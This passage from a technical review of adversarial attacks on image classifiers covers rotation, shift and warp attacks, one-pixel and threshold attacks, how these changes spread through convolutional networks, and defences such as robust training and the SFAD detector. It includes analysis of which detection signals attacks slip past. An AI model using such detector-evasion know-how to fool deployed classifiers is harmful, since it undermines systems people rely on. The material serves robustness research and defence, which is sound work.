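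| Dataset | Clean images | One random transformation | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Grid search fooled the classifier on 74% of the MNIST images it had originally classified correctly, 97% of those in CIFAR-10 and 59% of those in ImageNet. Ten random guesses cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 20%. The original one-pixel attack needed more than 12,000 queries per image on the same dataset and succeeded less often.

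Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a grid search over angles alone reduced accuracy to 24.7%, compared with 66.2% for shifts alone. On MNIST, most successful attacks needed both. Accuracy was 71.0% under the worst rotation, 89.8% under the worst shift and 26.0% under the worst combination.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search with full access to the network did only about as well as one random transformation. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many small peaks, with large flat areas on MNIST. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. The angles that fooled the ImageNet classifier were also scattered, so it might misclassify an image at 8° and 20° but not at 14°.

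Gradient methods can get stuck when searching over spatial transformations, but they reliably find high losses when an attacker changes pixel values directly. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that this is partly because spatial transformations have so few parameters. With thousands of pixel values to adjust, there is probably almost always some change that raises the loss further, but with three parameters there may be none. Having so few parameters also makes it practical to try every combination.

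### What the defences recovered

Engstrom and colleagues tested three defences. Augmentation applies a random rotation and shift to each training image. Robust training draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes training about six times slower. Test-time voting classifies several randomly transformed copies of each input and returns the most common label, without changing the network. The table shows accuracy under grid search.

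| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Robust training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Robust training and voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% |

Augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST but barely helped on ImageNet, where it also cut accuracy on clean images from 76.0% to 66.0%. A network trained on random transformations learns to handle typical ones, but the attacker searches for those it still gets wrong. Robust training did much better on ImageNet without reducing accuracy on clean images. When Engstrom and colleagues widened the training ranges to rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to about 13% of the image size, robust training with voting reached 98.5% accuracy on MNIST and 81.5% on CIFAR-10.

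Voting over rotated copies of an image works poorly on a network that has not learned to handle rotation. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under attack only from 2.8% to 7.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%. On MNIST, it made the standard network less accurate under attack. The copies are rotated by up to 15°, so if the attacker has already rotated the image by the full 30°, some copies can be rotated by as much as 45°, beyond the attacker's limit.

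Adversarial training against an L-infinity attack did not protect against spatial attacks. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 1.2%, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy was still only 6.0%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined the two kinds of attack, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. Defending against small pixel changes and defending against rotation seem to be mostly separate problems.

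### Whether black borders explain the result

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the network might instead be reacting to the black triangles or to the loss of whatever left the frame.

To test whether lost content explained the drop in accuracy, they placed each image on a larger black canvas so that no part of it could leave the frame, and trained new networks on these padded images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is lower than in the main experiment, so lost content can't be the main cause.

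On CIFAR-10, shifts seem to do more harm when they push part of the picture out of the frame. The worst shift lowered the standard network's accuracy by 26 percentage points when this happened, but by only 8 points on a larger canvas that kept the whole picture. Rotation was just as harmful on the larger canvas, reducing accuracy to 12.4%.

To test whether the attack depends on the black areas, they filled those areas with mirrored content on CIFAR-10. The attack still worked, with the standard network's accuracy under grid search at 5.4% with mirrored borders and 8.1% with black ones. The main experiment gave 2.8% with black borders, and the paper does not explain the difference, although it describes the set-up as the same.

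The border affects how well a defence works. A network trained on rotated images with black borders scored 59.9% under attack with black borders but 40.6% with mirrored ones. Training on both kinds changed these scores to 57.0% and 52.6%. Anyone who tests a defence with only one kind of border may overestimate it.

### Smooth warps

Researchers also use "spatial transformation" for attacks that bend the picture. A rotation or shift keeps all distances within the picture the same, whereas stAdv, which Xiao and colleagues introduced, gives every pixel its own small displacement. A handwritten digit might get a slightly longer stroke or a tighter curve.

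The set of displacements is called a flow field. For a 32 × 32 image, it has 2,048 numbers, two for each pixel. The attack looks for the flow field f that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ L_flow(f)

The first term is high while the classifier still scores some other class above the attacker's target. The second penalises roughness by adding up how much the displacements of each pair of neighbouring pixels differ. Xiao and colleagues set the weight τ to 0.05.

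The penalty limits how differently neighbouring pixels move, but not how far they move. If the whole image shifts by three pixels, the penalty is zero because every pixel moves by the same amount. If the image rotates by 30°, the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.52 pixels everywhere. A small local warp can therefore have a lower penalty than a rotation, even though the rotation leaves every shape intact.

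stAdv has thousands of numbers to adjust, too many for a grid search, so it uses the network's gradients. In white-box tests, its targeted attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images for three MNIST networks and about 99% for two CIFAR-10 networks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes a related method, ADef, that builds up the deformation over repeated steps. A black-box attacker could use gradients from a surrogate network, but the attack would work only if the warp also fooled the real network.

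Warps may be less natural than the description suggests. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that flow-based attacks tended to rearrange pixels within small regions and rarely changed the object's overall shape, whatever the weight of the smoothness penalty. The paper treats these attacks as a test of local weaknesses. Results for warps are therefore weak evidence about rotations, and a detector that catches one type of attack may miss the other.

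### When the true label changes

A person would read a handwritten 6 rotated by 180° as a 9, so a classifier that labels it "9" is correct and the rotated image is not an adversarial example. A program that compares the classifier's answer with the original image's label would still record a successful attack.

The 30° limit excludes this case, but there is no exact angle at which a 6 stops being a 6. People would start to disagree somewhere around 90°. The right limit also depends on the classes. A photograph of a coin shows a coin at any angle, but an arrow pointing left points up after a quarter turn. A digit classifier should not ignore rotation completely, because then it could not tell a 6 from a 9 of the same shape.

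The problem is harder for vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, because whether rotation changes the right answer depends on the question. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) separated questions that depend on the picture's orientation, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?", from those that do not, such as "Is the man wearing a gray suit?" They rotated each image through a full circle in 30° steps. Answers to the first kind changed much more often, as they should, but a considerable number of answers to the second kind also changed, and only these changes are clear evidence of error. A language model sorted the questions, so some may be in the wrong group.

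*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) directly tests how rotation can change an image's meaning, using images that show something different when upside down. Nine vision-language models were poor at predicting from the original image what it would show after a 180° turn, and they also struggled to pick out the rotated copy from four candidates.

### Sensitivity of newer models to shifts

The networks that Engstrom and colleagues attacked are now old. Azulay and Weiss tested similarly old networks in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) and found that a fixed one-pixel change, without any search, altered the output in about 30% of cases.

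Later measurements are lower, partly because the tests differ. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested crop-shifts on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that a random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label on only 5.5%. ResNet-50 is older than the 2018 paper, so the gap can't be due to better networks. One likely cause is that the earlier tests placed resized images inside a larger frame, a layout absent from the networks' training data.

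Shifman and Weiss also let an attacker choose the worst shift. The table gives the share of images on which the label changed.

| Model | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 6% | 14% |
| OpenCLIP | 15% | 35% |
| DINOv2 | 7% | 16% |

ConvNeXt-L is a newer convolutional network. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare them with one another. Both were trained on huge image collections. OpenCLIP did no better than ResNet-50, so scale alone did not solve the problem. A changed label is not always an error, because the original label may have been wrong.

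The features changed more often than the labels. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2 features to find the most similar image among 1,300 of the same class. The worst one-pixel shift changed the match in 38% of cases.

One defence against small shifts needs no retraining. It scores every possible crop of the image by a fixed rule and classifies only the highest-scoring crop. Two slightly shifted copies of an image contain mostly the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both. For DINOv2, this reduced the share of labels that a one-pixel shift could change from 7% to just over 1%, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The rule does not need to find the object, and even a random filter worked.

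Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested the vision transformer XCiT with cyclic shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. The worst of these 169 positions reduced ImageNet accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9% for the small version and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the nano version. They then redesigned the network so that its features move with the image, and the small version's accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. Training took 487 hours instead of 69. The new design also did better under crop-shifts than the ordinary XCiT and three other transformers, of which the plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy.

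### Sensitivity of newer models to rotation

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the grid with GeoRobust, a black-box tool. GeoRobust divides the range of possible transformations into boxes, queries the classifier at the centre of each, and keeps splitting the boxes that could still contain the worst case. It also uses these queries to estimate how fast the loss can change, which gives a bound on the loss between the queried points. Because this bound is an estimate, the paper's "verified" accuracy is a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof.

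They ran the tool on 18 ImageNet classifiers with rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and changes in size of up to 10%. Accuracy under attack varied widely:

| Classifier | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% |

The last three are vision transformers. The paper reports that larger networks are more robust, but Swin has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-101 and did much worse. An attacker may not need GeoRobust. In a separate test on a ResNet-50 with the same limits, GeoRobust and grid search both reduced accuracy to 46%, and random choice reduced it to 49%.

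Larger rotations can be much more damaging than shifts. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could mark out the objects in a picture using DINOv2's features. The overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762 on upright images and 0.760 after a cyclic shift, but 0.456 after a 90° rotation, even though the features were rotated back before scoring. The shift result looks better than the one Shifman and Weiss found for the same model, probably because the overlap score can stay the same when the features change.

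Vision-language models are also sensitive to shifts and rotations. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied horizontal cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of 30° either way. At least one of the shifts changed the answer on 19% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At least one of the two rotations changed it on 15% for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini. Across five open models, the rates ranged from 11% to 24% for shifts and from 14% to 30% for rotations. Rotation was especially harmful for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about text, changing answers on 26% of document images.

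Shifting, rotating, cropping and resizing images each changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with geometry, since such similar rates would be unlikely if the model reacted differently to each transformation. Sending the same unaltered image twice would show how often the answers change without any transformation.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-VL-2B in *Same Answer, Different Representations* and found that 6.2% of shifts and 12.2% of rotations changed its answer. At least one shift changed the answer on 16.8% of images, and at least one rotation did so on 16.6%. Rotation turned 390 correct answers into wrong ones but also 262 wrong answers into correct ones, so accuracy fell much less than the number of changed answers suggests. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. Some of the benchmark's questions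 concern positions and spatial relations, and for these a changed answer may be right.

*When Relations Break* (2026) tests models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about how objects in an image relate to each other. Rotating the images by 90° lowered accuracy on three benchmarks for every model tested this way. Part of the drop may come from questions whose correct answer changed with the rotation, since a quarter turn can change "above" to "beside".

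A model that recognised a rotation could correct for it. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify an image's rotation as 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and even this four-way choice was difficult for the leading models of the time.

These studies of vision-language models used a few fixed transformations and did not search for the worst one. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61% after one random transformation and 3% after a full grid search. An attacker who searched the same ranges on a vision-language model would therefore probably change many more answers than these studies report.

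## What the attacks change inside the network

The size of a change to an image poorly predicts how much the network's features change. Changing one pixel in a 1,024-pixel image of a cat can alter its features enough that the network labels it "dog". Moving a detailed photograph one pixel to the right changes most of its pixel values, but often leaves the label and much of the last layer's output unchanged.

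### Images, features and labels

Two photographs of different dogs differ at almost every pixel, but a network that labels both correctly usually gives them similar features in its last layers. The features can also change a lot without changing the label, since the label depends only on which class has the highest score.

Shifman and Weiss found that shifting an image changes its closest match within its class more often than its label. A random one-pixel crop-shift changed ResNet-50's label on 5.5% of images and the match on 24%. When an attacker chose the worst shift of nine pixels, the label changed on 30% of images and the match on 90%. A changed match shows that the features moved, but not how far, because a tiny movement can change the match when two candidates are almost equally close.

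### How one changed value spreads

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 × 3, across its input. At each position, a 3 × 3 filter multiplies the nine values under it by nine weights and adds the results. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map. If a greyscale pixel rises by 100 and the weight over it is 0.5, the sum at that position rises by 50. The pixel lies under the filter at nine positions, each time under a different weight, so nine sums can change.

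The next steps can erase the change. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so a sum that rises from −70 to −20 still gives zero, but one that rises from −10 to 40 gives 40. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so the 40 is lost if another value in its block is 90. The same coloured pixel can therefore have a large effect in one place and none in another.

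Each further 3 × 3 layer lets the change spread by one position in every direction. After n layers, it can reach (2n + 1)² positions, which is 9, 25, 49 and 81 for n = 1 to 4. The same formula gives the size of a feature's receptive field, the block of input pixels that can affect that feature. With only 3 × 3 layers, a change to a central pixel of a 32 × 32 image would need 16 layers to reach every edge.

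Pooling makes the spread much faster because it shrinks the grid. The table shows how a change to a central pixel spreads through the CIFAR-10 network that Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked in their SFAD experiments, assuming that each convolution pads its input to keep the grid the same size.

| After | Grid | Positions the change can reach | Share of grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 × 32 | 9 | 0.9% |
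| Convolution 2 | 32 × 32 | 25 | 2.4% |
| Pooling 1 | 16 × 16 | 9 | 3.5% |
| Convolution 4 | 16 × 16 | 49 | 19% |
| Pooling 2 | 8 × 8 | 16 | 25% |
| Convolution 5 | 8 × 8 | 36 | 56% |
| Convolution 6 | 8 × 8 | 64 | 100% |

These are upper limits, since ReLU and pooling can stop the change anywhere along the way.

A threshold attack changes the whole grid from the start, but by less at each position. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image adds up 27 weighted values. If all the weights have the same size w, a threshold attack with th = 10 can change a sum by at most 27 × 10 × w, or 270w. A pixel attack that changes all three colours of one pixel by 255 can change a sum by 765w, but only at nine positions. The threshold attack will usually change sums by much less than 270w, because the pattern of increases and decreases that changes one filter's sum the most will not do the same for another filter.

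### Propagation maps

In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) examined how far a one-pixel change spreads through a ResNet by comparing the features of original and attacked CIFAR-10 images at every convolutional layer. At each position, they subtracted the attacked image's features from the original's, then took either the maximum or the average over all the layer's filters. They call the result a propagation map. In each layer's plot, the brightest colour represents the largest value in that layer's original feature maps.

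The formulas as printed keep the sign of each difference, so they can miss part of the change. Suppose three filters give 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 at one position on the original image and 0.5, 3.5 and 1.0 on the attacked one. Subtracting the attacked values from the original ones gives 1.5, −3.0 and 0. The maximum is 1.5, so the map omits the larger change because it was an increase. The average is −0.5, because the increase and the decrease partly cancel. The paper's abstract refers to absolute differences, so the program may have ignored the signs.

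In the maximum version, the change from a successful attack began as a small spot and spread in the deeper layers. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map. Its strength rose and fell along the way. In the average version, the change stayed about equally strong throughout, and a few feature maps accounted for most of it.

Failed attacks often looked the same as successful ones. In one failed attack, the change was at least as strong at the last layer as in the successful attack, but the network still labelled the image "horse", with confidence falling from 99% to 52%. In another, the change spread similarly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. In a third, however, the change had almost vanished by the last layer, and the network still labelled the image "cat".

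Vargas and Su then averaged the maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks. The failed ones tended to lie farther from the centre of the image and were more evenly scattered, but the average difference at each layer did not separate the two groups. The size of the change in the features is therefore a poor predictor of whether the label will change. Its direction probably matters more, since a large change that raises the logits for "cat" and "dog" equally leaves their order unchanged.

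A propagation map can't serve as a detector by itself, because computing the map requires the original image. A detector has only the image it receives, so it must compare that image's features with those of other, clean images.

### Moving the altered pixel

Vargas and Su also tested whether the exact position of the pixel matters. For each successful attack, they applied the same colour change to the original image at one of the eight neighbouring pixels and, separately, at a pixel chosen at random from the whole image. They tried each once per image, without any new search.

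| Network | Original attack | Neighbouring pixel | Random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 33% | 31.3% | 3.1% |

The first column gives the share of the 5,000 test images that the search could fool. The other two give the share of those successful attacks (2,934 for LeNet and 1,638 for ResNet) that still worked after the pixel moved. About two-thirds of ResNet's successful attacks failed when the pixel moved by one place. Its 33% and 31.3% can't be compared directly because the first is a share of all test images and the second is a share of successful attacks.

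Attacking a neighbouring pixel succeeded about ten times as often as attacking a random one on ResNet, and seven times as often on LeNet. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak spots are receptive fields rather than single pixels. The overlap between adjacent pixels partly supports this. Two adjacent pixels share six of the nine positions each can reach in the first 3 × 3 layer, and 72 of 81 after four layers. But their argument that nearby pixels have the same effect on a convolution goes too far, because each pixel is multiplied by a different weight.

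### Which pixels influence the output

A saliency map shows how much a small change in each pixel would affect a chosen class's score. Grad-CAM shows which regions of a convolutional layer support that class. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, used both on a CIFAR-10 ResNet to compare the pixel attack with PGD, the white-box attack with an L-infinity limit.

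After a pixel attack, influence moved towards or away from the altered pixels. The maps changed mostly for the wrong class and little for the correct one. After PGD, influence became more diffuse around the object. The region that had supported the correct class now supported it much less and began to support the wrong class.

The paper shows these effects on selected images and does not report how often they occur. PGD and the threshold attack both limit the largest change to any value, but PGD uses gradients and can coordinate thousands of small changes much more precisely than the threshold attack's black-box search can. A threshold attack may diffuse influence in the same way, but this experiment did not test it.

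### Why a shift changes the features

Convolution alone would handle shifts well. If the image moves three pixels to the right, each feature map moves three positions to the right and its values stay the same (equivariance). Many networks then average each feature map over all its positions, which gives the same result wherever the object is (invariance). This assumes that nothing enters or leaves the frame and that the network keeps every position.

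Real networks discard positions because smaller grids take less computation to process. Zhang (2019) gives a short example in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. Max-pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place changes the pairs and gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average of the pooled row doubles from 0.5 to 1, though the pattern is the same.

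Max-pooling first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, which is equivariant to shifts, and then keeps every second result, which can break that equivariance. By the sampling theorem, keeping every second value preserves a pattern only if its finest detail repeats at most once every four positions. Finer detail undergoes aliasing, appearing as a false coarse pattern that depends on which positions the network kept.

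Zhang traced the loss of shift equivariance through a VGG network with five pooling steps, using cyclic shifts of CIFAR-10 images so that nothing left the frame. Every layer before the first subsampling was exactly equivariant. After one pooling step, this held only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further step doubled that interval. After five, it held only for multiples of 32 pixels, which return a 32-pixel image to its starting position. Without shifted images in training, the network gave two random shifts of the same picture the same label 88.1% of the time.

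In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss found the same pattern with depth on ImageNet. They trained simple classifiers on the features of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of labels for classifiers on early layers, and the share rose with depth. They also trained two similar CIFAR-10 networks, one of which kept every position. Both were about 80% accurate, but only that one was completely invariant to shifts. This is the clearest evidence that discarding positions causes the problem, although keeping them all takes a lot of computation on large images.

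### Repairs to the sampling step

Zhang fixes this by blurring the feature map slightly before discarding positions. In the example above, the two pooled rows become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same average. A stronger blur raised the VGG network's agreement between shifted copies from 88.1% to 96.3%. Training on shifted images without the blur raised agreement to 96.6%, and using both raised it to 98.4%.

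The blur is only a partial solution because later layers can bring fine detail back. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single bright point at two neighbouring positions. After blurring and sampling, one version is 0, 4, 4, 0 and the other is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8. A ReLU that first subtracts 5 turns them into 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, so the totals no longer match. (Their table has 6 instead of 1, but the totals still differ.) When they shrank ImageNet pictures and placed them in a larger frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted label about 15% of the time on networks with the blur.

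Another approach uses the features to choose which positions to keep, for example the set with the most energy. When the image moves by a whole pixel, the choice moves with it. Michaeli and Soudry applied this to the nano version of the transformer XCiT. The predicted label never changed under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but it changed on 12.5% of images under half-pixel ones. According to *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), this method does not remove aliasing, so it doesn't handle fractional shifts or ensure that the inner features move with the image. Aliasing also matters in normalization layers, which rescale features. According to *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), normalization layers that handle whole-pixel shifts handle all shifts only if they are free of aliasing.

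Fractional movement matters especially for rotation, which shifts almost every pixel by a fractional number of pixels and by a different amount from its neighbours. A network that handles every whole-pixel shift perfectly could still be sensitive to a two-degree rotation.

### What rotation, interpolation and borders add

Rotation also changes how well the picture fits the filters. Take a 3 × 3 filter with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, which responds to brightness that rises from left to right. Its response is 60 on an area that brightens by 10 per pixel in that direction. If the picture turns by 30°, the response falls to 60 × cos 30°, or about 52, while the response of a second filter, which detects brightness changes from top to bottom, grows from 0 to 30 in magnitude. Shifting the feature maps can't undo this, because part of the response has moved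 from one filter's map to another's. Later layers must have learned to treat the two combinations of responses as the same feature, which happens only if the training images contain enough rotated examples.

Interpolation changes local contrast. If a white line one pixel wide, with a value of 200 on a black background, moves sideways by half a pixel, it becomes two columns of 100, and the largest difference between neighbouring pixels falls by half. Rotation shifts different parts of a picture by different fractions of a pixel, so a straight line can be sharp in some stretches and blurred in others.

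The black border left by a rotation adds edges that were not in the picture. On a flat grey area with a value of 120, the left-to-right filter gives 0. Where that area meets a black corner, the filter's output can reach a magnitude of 360, more than at many real edges in the photograph. But Engstrom and colleagues tested mirrored borders and found that the attack does not depend on black corners.

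Shifman and Weiss tested an alias-free convolutional network that is completely invariant to cyclic shifts. This isolates the effect of the border, because the network's output can change only when a crop-shift replaces content at the edges. The worst one-pixel crop-shift changed the closest match on 10% of images and the label on 3%, compared with 54% and 14% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The networks differ in other ways too, but most of the sensitivity to small shifts seems to come from sampling, and a smaller part from the border.

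No similar comparison for rotation appears in these studies, so the relative importance of filter orientation, interpolation and borders remains unclear.

### Measuring where the features end up

Detectors usually summarise the features with a few statistics:

- The activation mean and variance are the average and the spread of the values in a layer or a single feature map.
- The distance to a class centre is the distance from the image's features to the average features of the training images in that class.
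- The distance to the nearest training examples is the average distance to, say, the ten training images with the most similar features.

These can disagree about the same image. In an invented example, a layer has only two features, and the cat class is centred at (4, 1) and the dog class at (1, 5). An attack moves a cat image's features from (3.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 3.5).

| Statistic | Before the attack | After the attack |
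|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Variance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Distance to cat centre | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Distance to dog centre | 4.3 | 1.6 |

A detector based on the mean and variance would miss the attack. One based on the class centres would measure the features as closer to "dog", but that matches the classifier's new label, so it isn't suspicious. The detector can still reject the image if a distance of 1.6 from the "dog" centre is unusually large for a real dog, for example if most dogs lie within 1.0.

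Aldahdooh and colleagues state that in the last layer, adversarial examples are indistinguishable from ordinary images of the wrong class. If so, a detector could not use distances in that layer and would need earlier layers. The claim fits high-confidence attacks best, because the final probabilities depend directly on the last layer's features. An image classified as "dog" with 55% confidence cannot have the same features there as a typical dog image classified with 99%. Many one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 reached only about 55% confidence.

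Of the three attacks, only the pixel attack had its effect on the features measured directly in the studies above. Vargas and Su measured how much the features changed, but not whether they moved closer to another class or away from the training images. None of the studies measured the features under the threshold attack, and the maps for PGD are the nearest substitute. The evidence for rotation is also indirect. The DINOv2 features that marked out objects well in upright images did much worse after a quarter turn, but that experiment did not use an attack or measure distances to other images.

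The effects of shifts are the best measured. Besides the closest-match test, Zhang compared each layer's features after a shift with a shifted copy of the original image's features. The comparison used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers. The resulting heat maps show that the distance jumps at each pooling step.

Azulay and Weiss compared an image's features before the shift, taken from ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, with those of the ten most similar training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label when the similarity was high, but changed it nearly 30% of the time when the similarity was low. The relationship was much the same for three networks, even though all of them had trained on shifted crops. They conclude that training on shifted images teaches invariance only for pictures that resemble the training set, such as a close-up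 of a dog's face in the middle of the frame. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) likewise notes that such training does not remove the causes in the network's design.

The images most easily misclassified after a shift therefore tend to be unusual before the attack. Azulay and Weiss also found that one network's confidence when classifying an image predicted how sensitive other networks would be to shifting it, though less well than the image's similarity to the training images did. A detector that rejects unusual or low-confidence images may catch some shifted images for this reason alone, and would probably reject many of them unshifted. Comparing its decisions on each image before and after the attack would show how much of the detection rate is due to the attack.

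## An experiment that separates three detection signals

SFAD is a detector that computes three signals on each image, which makes it possible to compare how they respond to the same attack. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) tested it on threshold, pixel and spatial-transformation attacks and reported how often each signal rejected an image. Low confidence caught most of the successful attacks of every kind. The selective score caught most of the successful spatial attacks but missed most of the threshold and pixel ones.

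### How the detector is built

SFAD leaves the attacked classifier unchanged. Aldahdooh and colleagues attach a small classifier to each of the network's last three layers, and each one predicts the image's label from that layer's features. A fourth classifier combines their predictions. With ten classes, it receives 30 probabilities, ten from each small classifier, and returns ten of its own. All four are trained only on clean images, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

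Each of the first three networks processes its features in several ways before classifying. One step adds slight random noise, another uses an autoencoder that compresses the features and tries to rebuild them, and a third enlarges the feature maps and then averages them back to their original size. These steps are meant to preserve the features of clean images better than those of adversarial examples, so that the detector's classifiers have lower confidence on adversarial examples.

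Aldahdooh and colleagues tested these steps by removing them, but only against white-box attacks. They measured the share of images that SFAD rejected or the attacked classifier still labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, removing all the processing lowered this share from 58% to 0.4% for PGD with a limit of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. For DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, the share fell only from 90% to 84%. The processing may therefore matter less for threshold and pixel attacks that also stop just past the boundary.

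Each of the four classifiers also learns to output a selective score, which serves as an accept-or-reject decision alongside the predicted label.

### The three rejection rules

SFAD rejects an image if at least one of these rules applies:

- Confidence: the fourth classifier's highest class probability is below a cut-off.
- Selective score: any of the four selective scores is below its own cut-off.
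- Mismatch: the fourth classifier and the attacked classifier give different labels.

The confidence score comes from the detector's fourth classifier, which can have low confidence on an image that the attacked classifier labels with high confidence. Aldahdooh and colleagues calculate a confidence cut-off for each of the four classifiers and apply the highest to the fourth, so the rule can be stricter than the fourth's own cut-off. If the cut-offs for the first three are 0.62, 0.71 and 0.58 and the fourth's own is 0.66, the fourth needs a confidence of at least 0.71.

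Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog. The fourth classifier gives "dog" 0.52 and "cat" 0.41, so the labels agree and there is no mismatch. All four selective scores are above their cut-offs, so they don't reject the image either. But SFAD rejects it because 0.52 is below the confidence cut-off of 0.71.

In the journal version of the paper, *Revisiting model’s uncertainty and confidences for adversarial example detection*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2022) describe setting the cut-offs on a subset of the clean test images, allowing the three rules together to reject at most 10% of them. The measured false positive rates were slightly higher, at 10.8% on MNIST and 10.9% on CIFAR-10. Mismatch has no cut-off to adjust, so its share of the false positives depends only on how often the two classifiers disagree about clean images.

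Using test images to set cut-offs may make the results look slightly better than they would on new data. The effect is probably small because there are only a few cut-offs to set.

### What each signal caught

The table gives the detection rate for successful attacks only, from Aldahdooh and colleagues.

| Dataset and attack | Confidence | Selective score | Mismatch | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
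| MNIST, threshold | 99.2% | 26.0% | 86.8% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, pixel | 99.1% | 28.0% | 86.8% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, spatial | 88.1% | 87.9% | 41.0% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, threshold | 92.8% | 10.9% | 39.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel | 93.1% | 10.8% | 38.9% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, spatial | 88.0% | 60.1% | 54.4% | 92.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a detector that used only the selective score would have missed about 89% of the successful threshold and pixel attacks. Confidence caught about 93% of the same images, so the misses don't show that these attacks are hard to detect. The combined detector caught more than 92% of the successful attacks of each kind on both datasets.

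Of the three attack types, spatial attacks were the hardest for the confidence signal to detect. It missed about 12% of them on both datasets. The selective score did well only on spatial attacks. In the journal version, Aldahdooh and colleagues write that the three signals complement each other, which fits the spatial results. Of 1,000 successful spatial attacks on MNIST, confidence detected 881 and the other two signals detected another 88. On CIFAR-10, confidence detected 880 and the other two added 48.

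For threshold and pixel attacks, the selective score and mismatch added almost nothing to the confidence signal. Confidence caught 928 of 1,000 successful threshold attacks on CIFAR-10, and the other two signals caught four more. Without confidence, detection at the same cut-offs would have fallen from 93% to between 39% and 50%. The upper figure assumes that the other two signals never caught the same image. An attacker who could get past the confidence rule would have a good chance of getting past the whole detector.

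When an attack succeeds, the attacked classifier's label is wrong, so if the detector's fourth classifier agrees with it, the fourth classifier has made the same mistake. The mismatch results show that this happened on 61% of the successful threshold attacks on CIFAR-10 but on only 13% of those on MNIST. SFAD still caught most of the CIFAR-10 images because the fourth classifier gave the wrong label with low confidence.

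### Counting the failed attacks

Many of the altered images did not fool the classifier, and SFAD rejected most of these too. The last column of the next table, calculated from Aldahdooh and colleagues' figures, shows the share of these correctly labelled images that SFAD rejected.

| Dataset and attack | Still labelled correctly | Rejected, all altered images | Rejected, successful attacks | Rejected, failed attacks |
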